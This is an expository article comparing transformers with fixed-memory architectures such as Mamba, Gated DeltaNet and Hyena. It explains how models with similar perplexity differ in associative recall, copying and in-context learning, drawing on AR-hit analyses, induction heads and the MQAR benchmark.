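# Language models with similar perplexity but different recall, copying and in-context learning

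## Next-token loss and the architectures being compared

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text before it. Two models with different architectures (internal designs) can do this almost equally well on average and still differ widely in how well they use earlier text. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared a transformer with four models whose memory has a fixed size. When the next word completed a rare word pair already present in the text, the four models' average errors were 0.12 to 0.22 nats (a unit explained below) higher than the transformer's. On all other words, they differed from the transformer's by at most 0.04 nats. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar split using benchmark scores instead of prediction error. Fixed-memory models of up to 8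 billion parameters matched or beat transformers on standard tests, yet could not reliably retrieve a fact from a text of 500 tokens.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which in Lindqvist and Orvieto's models has 32,000 entries. At each position the model outputs one probability for every entry. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Natural logarithms give a result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss of the model on a text of T tokens is the average:

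L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Perplexity is the exponential of this average loss, e^L, and lower is better for both measures. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, their average is 2.30, and the perplexity is e^2.30, or 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 and a loss of 10.4 nats.

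A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured a loss of 2.40 nats (perplexity 11.01) for a small transformer and 2.45 nats (perplexity 11.60) for Hyena, a convolution-based model of similar size. The difference of 0.05 nats makes Hyena's perplexity about 5% higher.

Next-token loss and perplexity both average over all tokens, so doing much worse on a few tokens barely changes them. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's test text, 1.7% of tokens complete a rare pair already seen. The largest gap they found on those tokens, 0.22 nats, therefore adds less than 0.004 nats to the overall loss.

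### Softmax attention

The models compared here mostly share one structure. Each model turns every token into a vector of d numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into next-token probabilities. A typical layer has a sequence mixer, which carries information between positions, followed by a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The architectures differ mainly in the sequence mixer.

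In the transformer the sequence mixer is softmax attention. At each position the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The key works as a label for the position, the value is the content that later positions can take from it, and the query describes the label that the current position needs. The layer then

1. takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every position so far, which gives a high score where the two vectors point the same way;
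2. raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the weights add up to one (this is the softmax);
3. adds up the values in proportion to their weights.

In one line:

o_t = Σ_i [exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)] v_i

Real models also scale the scores based on the dimension of the vectors and run many such lookups, called heads, in parallel in each layer.

If three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 0, their weights are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The exponential makes the lookup selective. If one token scores 10 and a thousand others score 0, the first still receives 96% of the weight, and the output is nearly an exact copy of its value.

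This precision has a price. During training the layer compares every position with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length: a text twice as long needs four times as many. When the model generates text, it has to keep the key and value of every token it has read. This store is the key-value cache. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give its size as

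2 × (texts processed together) × (tokens) × (layers) × (key-value heads per layer) × (numbers per head) × (bytes per number)

where the 2 stands for keys and values. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and so does the work for each new token. In return, every earlier token remains separately available.

### A memory of constant size

Linear attention, which dates from 2020, removes the exponential. The weight of position i is then simply q_t · k_i, and the output is the sum of (q_t · k_i) v_i over all positions so far. The query is the same in every term of that sum, so the layer can add up the key-value products first and apply the query afterwards. It needs only a matrix S, which it updates once per token:

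S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T, with output o_t = S_t^T q_t

Here k_t v_t^T is the table of all products of an entry of the key with an entry of the value. With keys and values of d numbers each, S has d × d entries, however long the text becomes. The cost of each new token is constant too. (The original version also transforms the keys and queries and divides by a running total, which many later versions drop.)

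An example with d = 2 shows how the memory works and how it fails. Storing the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 7) under the key (0, 1) sets the rows of S to (3, 5) and (2, 7), so the query (1, 0) returns exactly (3, 5). Storing (10, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys, then changes the first row to (9, 5), and the same query returns (9, 5). At most d keys can be orthogonal in d dimensions, so items interfere once more than d are stored. Tan and colleagues distinguish coverage from addressability. A fixed-size state can carry some influence of the whole text, but a later query can no longer single out an individual token.

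Most newer designs alter how the memory changes from one token to the next. Lindqvist and Orvieto set out the rules in a common notation:

| Model | Update of the memory | Added to plain linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T | one decay factor per head |
| Gated linear attention (GLA) | S_t = Diag(α_t) S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T | a separate decay factor for each row |
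| DeltaNet | S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | the delta rule |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | one decay factor per head and the delta rule |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) Diag(α_t) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | decay for each row and the delta rule |

The decay factor, or forget gate, is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, that shrinks the old contents before the model adds the new pair. Small differences in it matter over long distances. At a constant 0.999 per token, 61% of an item's strength is left after 500 tokens, compared with less than 1% at 0.99.

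Under the delta rule, the layer reads out what S currently returns for the new key, subtracts this from the new value, and writes the difference, or error, scaled by a factor β_t. If the key (1, 0) comes back with the new value (4, 4) after the two entries in the earlier example, plain addition leaves (7, 9) under that key, a mixture of old and new, while the delta rule with β_t = 1 leaves (4, 4). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses this distinction to sort recent models. Mamba-2 and its successor Mamba-3 add to a decayed memory, while the DeltaNet family writes the error. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced combining the gate with the delta rule, on the reasoning that the gate clears out stale material and the delta rule keeps individual associations accurate. Neither enlarges the memory, and overlapping keys still interfere with one another.

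Mamba-type state-space models use a similar recurrence, but one derived from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Earlier state-space models applied the same rules for keeping, writing and reading information at every position. Mamba computes these rules from each token, so it can write an important token strongly to its state and ignore a filler word.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading language models before the transformer, also have gates and a memory of constant size, but the memory is a vector and the gates depend on the network's own previous output. Each step must therefore wait for the previous one. The newer linear recurrences avoid this dependence and can process a training text in parallel. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses this advantage.

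Gated convolutions, such as Hyena, combine earlier positions using learned weights that depend on how far back each position is, not on its token. They then multiply the result, entry by entry, with a transformed copy of the input. The compute needed to train them grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but a fixed filter is poorly suited to looking up information whose distance varies from one text to the next.

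Many linear-attention models also contain a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it, which affects recall. To continue a repeated phrase, a model needs to store each token as a value whose key comes from the preceding token. Without the convolution, the key and value written together come from the same position. The convolution adds information from the preceding token to the key, so a single layer can link the two tokens.

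### How much smaller the fixed memory is

Olmo Hybrid is a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues built it as a close counterpart to a transformer, Olmo 3, and calculated how much memory one layer of each type needs during generation, at two bytes per number:

| Type of layer | Size per layer | Relative to Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 32K tokens, 32 key-value heads | 512 MiB | 485× |
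| Grouped-query attention, 32K tokens, 8 key-value heads | 128 MiB | 121× |
| Grouped-query attention over the last 4,096 tokens only | 16 MiB | 15.2× |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB | 1× |

The cache formula gives the first figure as 32,768 tokens × 32 heads × 128 numbers per head × 2 for keys and values × 2 bytes per number, or 512 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes). The Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 heads, each with a 96 × 192 matrix. Grouped-query attention saves space because several query heads share one set of keys and values, and the sliding window in the third row saves more by dropping keys and values older than 4,096 tokens.

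The ratio of 485 holds only at 32K tokens, because it doubles whenever the text doubles in length. Full attention adds 8,192 numbers to its cache with every token, so after 68 tokens, about a short paragraph, its cache is larger than the Gated DeltaNet layer's fixed state of 552,960 numbers.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model combines fixed-state layers with some softmax attention. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Sequential hybrids use one mechanism per layer. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 softmax layers. Parallel hybrids run both mechanisms in the same layer and add the outputs, as Falcon-H1 does with Mamba-2 and attention. Olmo Hybrid is sequential, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer.

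At that ratio, a hybrid cuts memory nearly fourfold, far less than the 485-fold difference between single layers. With 32 layers of full attention at 32K tokens, the cache takes 16 GiB. Replacing 24 of those layers with Gated DeltaNet reduces the total to about 4 GiB, nearly all of it in the eight remaining attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced retrieval inside hybrids and found that the linear layers construct the query that the softmax layers use to look up the answer.

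Hybrids have become common. Tan and colleagues classed none of 6 model releases from 2022–2023 as hybrid, 9 of 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of 27 from 2026, though their broader category includes models that only mix local with global attention. None of the eleven strong open-weight models they examined in September 2026 relied on a fixed state alone. Kimi K3, for example, has three KDA layers for each layer of a compressed form of softmax attention.

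### The scaling law and the cost of training

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and read more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers and summarised their losses in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data, since no model can fully predict what people write. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite in size, and the third is the loss added because the training data is finite. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses this form.

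The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Merrill and colleagues fitted the law separately to transformers and hybrids and found α and β between 0.21 and 0.26. At β = 0.22, doubling the training text removes only about 14% of the third term. They fitted the law to models of up to about 1 billion parameters, yet predicted the final losses of the two 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%. Those losses were 2.17 nats for Olmo 3 (a perplexity of 8.8) and 2.14 nats for Olmo Hybrid (8.5).

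The cost of a training run follows from the same two quantities. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reasoned that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and that the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

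C ≈ 6ND

For 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the Olmo Hybrid run, C is about 2.3 × 10^23 operations. This estimate leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with text length. Kaplan and colleagues considered this acceptable when the model's width d is much larger than one twelfth of the text length. For a model with a width of 4,096, one twelfth of the text length equals the width at about 49,000 tokens, so the estimate understates the compute needed to train a transformer on texts approaching that length. Together, the two formulas convert a difference in loss into a difference in training compute, and an architecture's compute-equivalent gain expresses such a difference as a factor.

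## What "matched on perplexity" means, and how LSTMs fell behind on later tokens

Researchers may call two models "matched" when they have the same number of parameters, train on the same text, use the same training compute, or end with the same loss. Often the word means only that the losses came out close. A comparison normally fixes one or two of these and lets the others vary, and the result can depend on which ones are fixed.

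### What researchers hold equal

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same 1,024-token context. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. They also tested a recurrent transformer, which applies the same layers several times. It did slightly better than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than one that used the same amount of compute, because each reuse of a parameter takes more computation.

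*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) used stricter controls. It compared a transformer and eight fixed-state models that differed only in the sequence mixer. The largest versions had about 940 million parameters each and were trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers also tuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for each model. Some earlier studies had used a single learning rate for all architectures, which probably favoured some of them.

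Models with equal parameters and equal data use equal compute only under the approximation C ≈ 6ND. MesaNet, the new model in that study, takes up to 30 steps to solve a small optimisation problem at every token, so it needs more operations than a Gated DeltaNet with the same number of parameters. Training time can differ too. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) resized parts of its own model to match a transformer's parameter count, but the model still took 3.4 times as long to train as the transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens.

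Equal final loss is the hardest condition to arrange because researchers can't set a loss in advance. They have to train several models of different sizes, or fit a scaling law, to find two that reach the same loss. Most published comparisons therefore use models with equal parameter counts, equal data, roughly equal compute, and losses that are close but not equal.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss of a model varies by about 0.02 nats between runs with different random seeds. In tests on a 3-million-parameter model, they put the variation at 0.05 nats and advised averaging several runs before trusting any smaller difference. Tandon and colleagues, using 760-million-parameter models, treated only differences of about 0.001 nats as noise. By Kaplan and colleagues' standard, many of the losses in this literature are indistinguishable.

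### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose someone sorts the tokens of a test text into groups, so that every token belongs to exactly one. If w_g is the share of tokens in group g, and L_g is the model's average loss on them, then

L = Σ_g w_g L_g

This is exact. The losses in each group add up to the number of tokens in the group times L_g, and dividing the grand total by the length of the text turns those numbers into shares. For two models A and B on the same text, the overall gap splits up in the same way:

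L_B − L_A = Σ_g w_g (L_B,g − L_A,g)

The groups must depend only on the text. If they depended on which tokens a model predicted poorly, the shares would differ between models and the second formula would not hold.

Some invented numbers show what can happen when one group is small:

| | Loss on a rare group (2% of tokens) | Loss on all other tokens (98%) | Overall loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
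| Model A | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.470 | 11.82 |
| Model B | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.490 | 12.06 |
| Model C | 2.00 | 2.48 | 2.470 | 11.83 |

On the rare group, model A typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, and model B only 14%. This large difference in ability raises B's overall loss by only 0.02 nats, no more than changing the random seed might. Model C is as bad as B on the rare group but 0.02 nats better on everything else, so its overall loss equals A's.

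Two models have the same average loss if one is worse by δ on a share w of the tokens and better by wδ/(1 − w) on the rest. If two models differ by 0.01 nats per token overall but tie on 99% of the tokens, they differ by an average of 1 nat on the remaining 1%.

A real example, with position in the text as the grouping, comes from *Dynamical Kernel Attention* (2026), which tested a new attention mechanism on blocks of 512 tokens. Compared with the new mechanism, one baseline had 3.6% higher perplexity on the first 64 positions, 0.3% higher on the next 192, and the same on the last 256. The three bands hold 12.5%, 37.5% and 50% of the tokens. Weighting the differences by those shares gives about 0.6%, close to the 0.5% measured over the whole block. (Percentages of perplexity add up this way only when they are small, since it is the losses that average exactly.)

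For the newer architectures, the rare group that matters most is AR-hits, tokens that complete a word pair already seen in the same context. Researchers first told the architectures apart with a simpler grouping, by token position.

### LSTMs and transformers, token by token

Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss of LSTMs and transformers at each position in the 1,024-token context. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on early tokens, but their loss leveled off after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' loss kept falling to the end of the context. This was true of every LSTM size they plotted, so larger LSTMs predicted better overall but made little more use of distant text.

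The LSTM's weakness began before position 100, so it affected more than 90% of the tokens in a 1,024-token context. This clearly raised the LSTM's average loss, so the transformer's lead can also be expressed as a saving in training compute.

For the transformers, the loss at position T followed a power law: it fell in proportion to T raised to a negative exponent. With an exponent of −0.5, for example, the part of the loss that follows the law would halve each time the position quadrupled, falling to an eighth of its first-token value by the 64th token and a thirty-second by the 1,024th. Most of the benefit of context therefore comes early, but the loss keeps falling for as long as the model can use more context. The larger transformers had steeper exponents, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that these models were better at recognising patterns quickly. They were unsure why the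 loss follows a power law. It might come from the statistics of language, in which distant words remain weakly related, or from the architecture and its training.

A model's loss at each position also depends on its training. The transformers learned to use nearby text first and longer-range relationships later, so a comparison that stops training early would tend to understate the gap between LSTMs and transformers on late tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also trained some transformers on contexts of only eight tokens. Even modestly sized ones beat the largest model trained on 1,024-token contexts at the first few positions, because all their capacity could go to those positions. A lead on early tokens can therefore come from a shorter training context, even when the architecture is the same.

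### What LSTMs did with distant words

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) had already studied how an LSTM uses its context by measuring how much the loss rose when the context was damaged. The researchers trained the LSTM normally on two small datasets, Penn Treebank news articles and WikiText-2 Wikipedia articles, and changed the input only at test time.

In the first experiment, the model received only the most recent n tokens, with n between 5 and 1,000. Perplexity came within about 1% of its value with unlimited context once n reached 150 on the news articles and 250 on Wikipedia, or about 200 on average. Changing the model's size, the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training) or the span over which training passes errors back made the model better or worse overall, but it didn't change the number of tokens needed to come within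 that 1%.

The distance did vary with the word being predicted. Frequent words (those occurring at least 800 times in the training text) gained nothing from context beyond the last 50 tokens, whereas rarer words needed more than 200. Determiners such as "the" depended on the last 10 tokens, while nouns and verbs benefited from distant text. Distant context thus matters most for uncommon words, which have less weight in an average over all tokens.

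Khandelwal and colleagues then tested what the LSTM retained about distant words by shuffling or reversing parts of a 300-token context. Rearranging words within a 20-token stretch raised the loss substantially only in the most recent 20 tokens. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing them with random text raised the loss. The LSTM retained rough information about which distant words had occurred, but not about their order.

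When the next word had already appeared within the last 50 tokens, removing those earlier occurrences made the LSTM's predictions considerably worse, so it was evidently copying them. When the word had appeared only further back, replacing it with another word made no difference. To copy these more distant words, the model relied heavily on an added cache, a separate store of past words and their contexts.

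The figure of 200 tokens seems to conflict with the plateau before 100 that Kaplan and colleagues observed two years later. The two teams used different text and models, and they measured different things. A 1% change in perplexity is about 0.01 nats, which would be hard to see on a plot, so an LSTM may gain a little from tokens 100 to 200 while its curve looks flat. The experiment in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* may also exaggerate the model's dependence on context, because the LSTM had never trained on damaged input. A model trained on shortened contexts would probably have lost less.

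### Newer fixed-state models

Linear attention's matrix memory holds much more than an LSTM's vector, and its loss mostly no longer plateaus early. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) compared linear attention, which keeps a compressed record of the whole text, with attention restricted to an exact record of recent tokens, using equal memory for both. With a window of 32 tokens, the restricted model's loss stopped improving after about 100 tokens. Linear attention kept improving across all 1,024 and did better at every context length and compute budget tested.

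The newer models still do worse relative to full attention as the text goes on. Von Oswald and colleagues subtracted their transformer's loss from that of each fixed-state model at every token position. Most fixed-state models had lower loss than the transformer up to about the 64th token and higher loss after that. MesaNet and a variant that alternated its layers with Hawk layers kept their advantage longest, beyond the 512th token. Hawk is a recurrent model with a vector memory like an LSTM's. On its own, it had the lowest loss of all the models over the first 64 tokens and then deteriorated sharply.

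LSTMs had only equalled transformers on early tokens. These newer models beat transformers there, so their early gains can cancel their later losses on real text, as in model C above. MesaNet matched the transformer's average perplexity over 2,048 tokens because its better predictions at the start offset its worse ones at the end. On a set of tests that required finding information in a passage, the transformer scored 52% and MesaNet 42%.

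Tandon and colleagues suggest why a fixed-state model can be better at the beginning of a text, where there is little to remember. They base their explanation on a similar pattern in their own model, TTT-E2E, a transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. To compensate, it continues to train part of its weights on the text, in steps of 1,000 tokens. Before the first step, it performs exactly the same computation as an ordinary transformer, yet its loss is already lower. Tandon and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer's weights have to suit every position in a long context at once, which leaves less capacity for any one of them, whereas TTT-E2E can adjust its weights later. The eight-token transformers of Kaplan and colleagues also support this explanation. It is unknown whether it applies to the early lead of Hawk or Gated DeltaNet, since neither team tested it.

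### Why the length of the test matters

If the gap in loss between two models changes along the text, the average gap depends on how long the test passages are. For example, if a fixed-state model were 0.05 nats better than a transformer on each of the first 64 tokens and 0.02 nats worse on each token after that, its average loss would be 0.015 nats lower on passages of 128 tokens. The two models would tie at 224 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the transformer's average loss would be 0.018 nats lower, close to its 0.02-nat advantage on each late token.

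Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar result when they compared Hawk, a recurrent model, with a transformer. On LAMBADA, a test whose passages come from novels and average 78 tokens, Hawk had a perplexity of 26.67 and the transformer 27.16, so Hawk was 2% better. On scientific papers from the Qasper collection, cut to 2,048 tokens, Hawk scored 14.89 and the transformer 12.86, so Hawk was 16% worse. This reversal is as expected from the position curves, though novels and scientific papers differ in more than length.

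A test's stated sequence length can also overstate how much relevant context each token has. Von Oswald and colleagues filled each 2,048-token sequence by joining shorter documents, a common practice, so a token halfway through may belong to a document that has just begun. They acknowledge that this may bias both training and testing towards short texts. This bias would tend to make a fixed-state model look closer to a transformer than it would on continuous documents.

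When tested on books, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet kept falling further behind full attention as the context lengthened from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, even though both had extra layers of attention over the last 8,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues had trained models of 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens, then adapted a separate copy of each model to each context length.

The separate copies avoid a problem with testing models on sequences longer than any they were trained on. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) says that a model generalises to a greater length if its perplexity at later positions never rises above the best value it reached within the training length. By this standard Mamba-2 and gated linear attention often fail, though less so after training on longer contexts. When von Oswald and colleagues tested models trained on sequences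 of 2,048 tokens at lengths of up to 32,000, the transformer also broke down, as did Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, while Gated DeltaNet and MesaNet did far better. A fixed-state model may therefore beat a transformer on such a test for reasons that have little to do with how much either can remember.

### Falling loss as a measure of in-context learning

The decline in loss along a text is also one of the standard definitions of in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned it into a score:

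score = (average loss on the 500th token) − (average loss on the 50th token)

The score is averaged over many texts, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token contexts used in the tests. An LSTM whose loss levels off before the 100th token would score close to zero.

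Olsson and colleagues contrast this definition with a narrower one, in which a model sees a few worked examples of a task, such as translation, and then has to do the next one. The loss-based score needs no choice of task and covers every way earlier text helps, but it does not separate them. A repeated surname, a settled topic, a familiar layout and a rule inferred from examples all lower the loss on later tokens. Models can also rank differently on different tasks. In von Oswald and colleagues' tests, MesaNet beat the transformer at unscrambling words after 100 examples, with 10.1% correct against 7.0%, but was worse at translation.

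The score's second weakness is that it measures the change in loss and ignores the level. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and another has 2.8 and 2.5. The second model predicts better at both positions, but the first has the stronger score, −0.4 against −0.3. Olsson and colleagues found something similar when they compared transformers of different sizes. After an early stage of training in which in-context learning appears suddenly, a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters had almost the same score. The large model was better at every position, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens, well before the 50th token, where the score begins. The result changed little when they chose other positions, in contexts of up to 8,192 tokens.

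A fixed-state model that predicts better than another model at the 50th token but worse at the 500th gets a poor score partly because it started well. Comparing the two models' losses at each position avoids this problem by showing whether a loss curve is flat because the model learns little from the context or because it was already good at the start.

Even a full curve of loss by position averages over all the tokens that share a position. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than the full-attention transformer at every position. Tandon and colleagues also hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked each model to retrieve it. The transformer succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. With shorter texts, TTT-E2E succeeded 46% of the time at 16,000 tokens, 24% at 32,000 and 13% at 64,000. These rates are close to the chance that a randomly placed pass-key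 falls within the last 8,000 tokens, the only part of the text that TTT-E2E's attention can reach.

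## Associative recall: finding what was mentioned earlier

Associative recall means retrieving something seen earlier in a text from a partial cue. If an article introduces the lyricist Tim Rice and later repeats "Tim", the first name is the cue and the model has to retrieve the surname. Often the pairing is new to the model, as when a story mentions that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen, so the model has to use the context instead of knowledge from training. Researchers worked on this problem long before language models, and the network that John Hopfield proposed in 1982 was an associative memory.

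### The two-step lookup in a transformer

A transformer normally needs two attention layers for this. Suppose the text contains "Tim Rice" and, much later, "Tim".

1. In the first of the two layers, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about that token into its own vector. The vector for "Rice" now also records that "Tim" came before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, calls this a previous-token head.
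2. In a later layer, a second head forms a query at the new "Tim" that matches any key marked "preceded by Tim". The key at "Rice" fits, so that position gets most of the softmax weight, and its value raises the probability of "Rice" as the next token.

The second head is the induction head. A single attention layer can't do the same job. It could match the new "Tim" with the old one, but the value stored there describes "Tim", not the word that followed. It also can't match the new "Tim" with "Rice", because the two positions share no information until an earlier layer links them, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

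Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as an attention head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's probability (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on familiar phrases, so a head that passes this test is applying a general rule. The same rule can copy whole passages, since each copied token becomes the cue for the next.

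The evidence for this mechanism is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of context. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and feed-forward networks. Other heads also help models use context. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads are mostly distinct from function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates and tend to be slightly deeper in the model.

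### The recall gap in gated convolutions

By 2023 several gated convolutions had come close to transformers in perplexity. Arora and colleagues wanted to know which tokens made up the remaining difference. They trained 17 models with five architectures and between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, most of them on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They then sorted the tokens of the test text into two groups. A token is an AR-hit if

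- it and the token before it form a pair that has already occurred in the same context, and
- that pair occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data.

The second condition excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can complete from memory. AR-hits made up 6.4% of the tokens. The table gives perplexities for the two larger model sizes that Arora and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens. H3 is a state-space model with gating, and RWKV is a recurrent network, but Arora and colleagues show that both can be written as gated convolutions.

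| Model | Parameters (millions) | All tokens | AR-hits | Other tokens | Share of gap from AR-hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| H3 | 168 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |
| Hyena | 158 | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| RWKV | 169 | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| Attention | 360 | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | – |
| H3 | 357 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 65.8% |
| Hyena | 358 | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98.2% |
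| RWKV | 351 | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 | 100% |

On AR-hits, the smaller transformer typically gave the correct token a probability of 46%, while the smaller Hyena gave it 20%. Hyena predicted all other tokens slightly better than the transformer did.

The last column is the share of AR-hits multiplied by the difference in loss on them, divided by the overall difference in loss. For the smaller Hyena, the loss on AR-hits was 1.61 nats against 0.77, which adds 0.064 × 0.84, or 0.054 nats, to its overall loss. The overall gap was 0.052 nats, because Hyena's loss was slightly lower on the other tokens. Arora and colleagues cap results above 100% at 100%. Their best-known figure, 82%, is the average over H3, Hyena and RWKV at three sizes.

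Some of these percentages don't follow from the perplexities printed beside them. For the 358-million-parameter Hyena, the formula gives about 65%, not 98.2%. Recalculating all nine models lowers the average to about 75%, which is still a large share to come from one token in sixteen.

A large Hyena did worse on AR-hits than a much smaller transformer, even though its overall perplexity was better. Arora and colleagues trained a Hyena with 1.4 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and their smallest transformer, with 73 million parameters, on a fifth as much text. Hyena's overall perplexity was 9.65 and the transformer's was 12.99, but on AR-hits Hyena's was 3.43 and the transformer's was 2.41. Hyena's deficit on AR-hits was also greater for rarer pairs. At about 350 million parameters, its perplexity was 1.85 points higher than the transformer's on all AR-hits, and 12.0 points higher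 on pairs that had occurred only once in training.

Most AR-hits fell within 100 tokens of the earlier pair, with a long tail of more distant ones. In one article about the video game SubSpace, both Hyena and the transformer completed the name after a short gap, but only the transformer did so when the gap exceeded 1,000 tokens.

### Why earlier tests had missed it

This was surprising because gated convolutions had already passed tests of associative recall. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) introduced H3 with one such test. The model read a few letter-digit pairs followed by one of the letters, and had to give the digit paired with it. For "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2. H3 scored 99.8% and attention 100%, while two older state-space models scored 86% and 78%. The results seemed to carry over to real text. On web pages, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, close to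 the transformer's 20.6, while S4D, one of the older models, reached 24.9.

The sequences in that test were 20 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 10. Arora and colleagues gave two reasons such tests were too easy. First, each sequence contained a single query, always at the end, whereas ordinary text requires many recalls at many positions and distances. Second, the vocabulary was smaller than the model's width, so every token could have its own dimension. Real vocabularies are far larger than the width, so a model must tell apart keys that overlap.

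Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) corrects both faults. At every position, the model must check whether the current token has appeared before and, if so, output the token that followed it. After the pairs

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

the queries A, C, F, E, B require the answers 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. In the experiments the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. The pairs came at the start of the sequence, and each key returned later at a distance drawn from a power law, to imitate the distances in real text.

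Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, with widths in the same range. Attention solved the task at every sequence length with a width of 64. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. A convolutional model's filters are fixed, so they can't adjust to the distance between a key and its repetition. The model has to carry tokens from all distances forward at once, and it needs more dimensions to keep them apart.

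The same test showed a gap between two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained. RWKV's perplexity on the recalled values rose as the number of pairs increased from 16 to 256, while the perplexity of Llama 2, a transformer, stayed flat. The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison is less controlled than the others.

Later work weakened the rule about width. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, repeated the experiments with a finer search over learning rates than Arora and colleagues, who had tried four for each architecture. Attention worked at a wide range of rates, but Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and close to their best in a narrow band that a coarse search could miss. With careful tuning, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width. Hyena improved but remained well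 behind attention at small widths. The rule therefore describes Mamba poorly, and tuning explains part of Hyena's original deficit.

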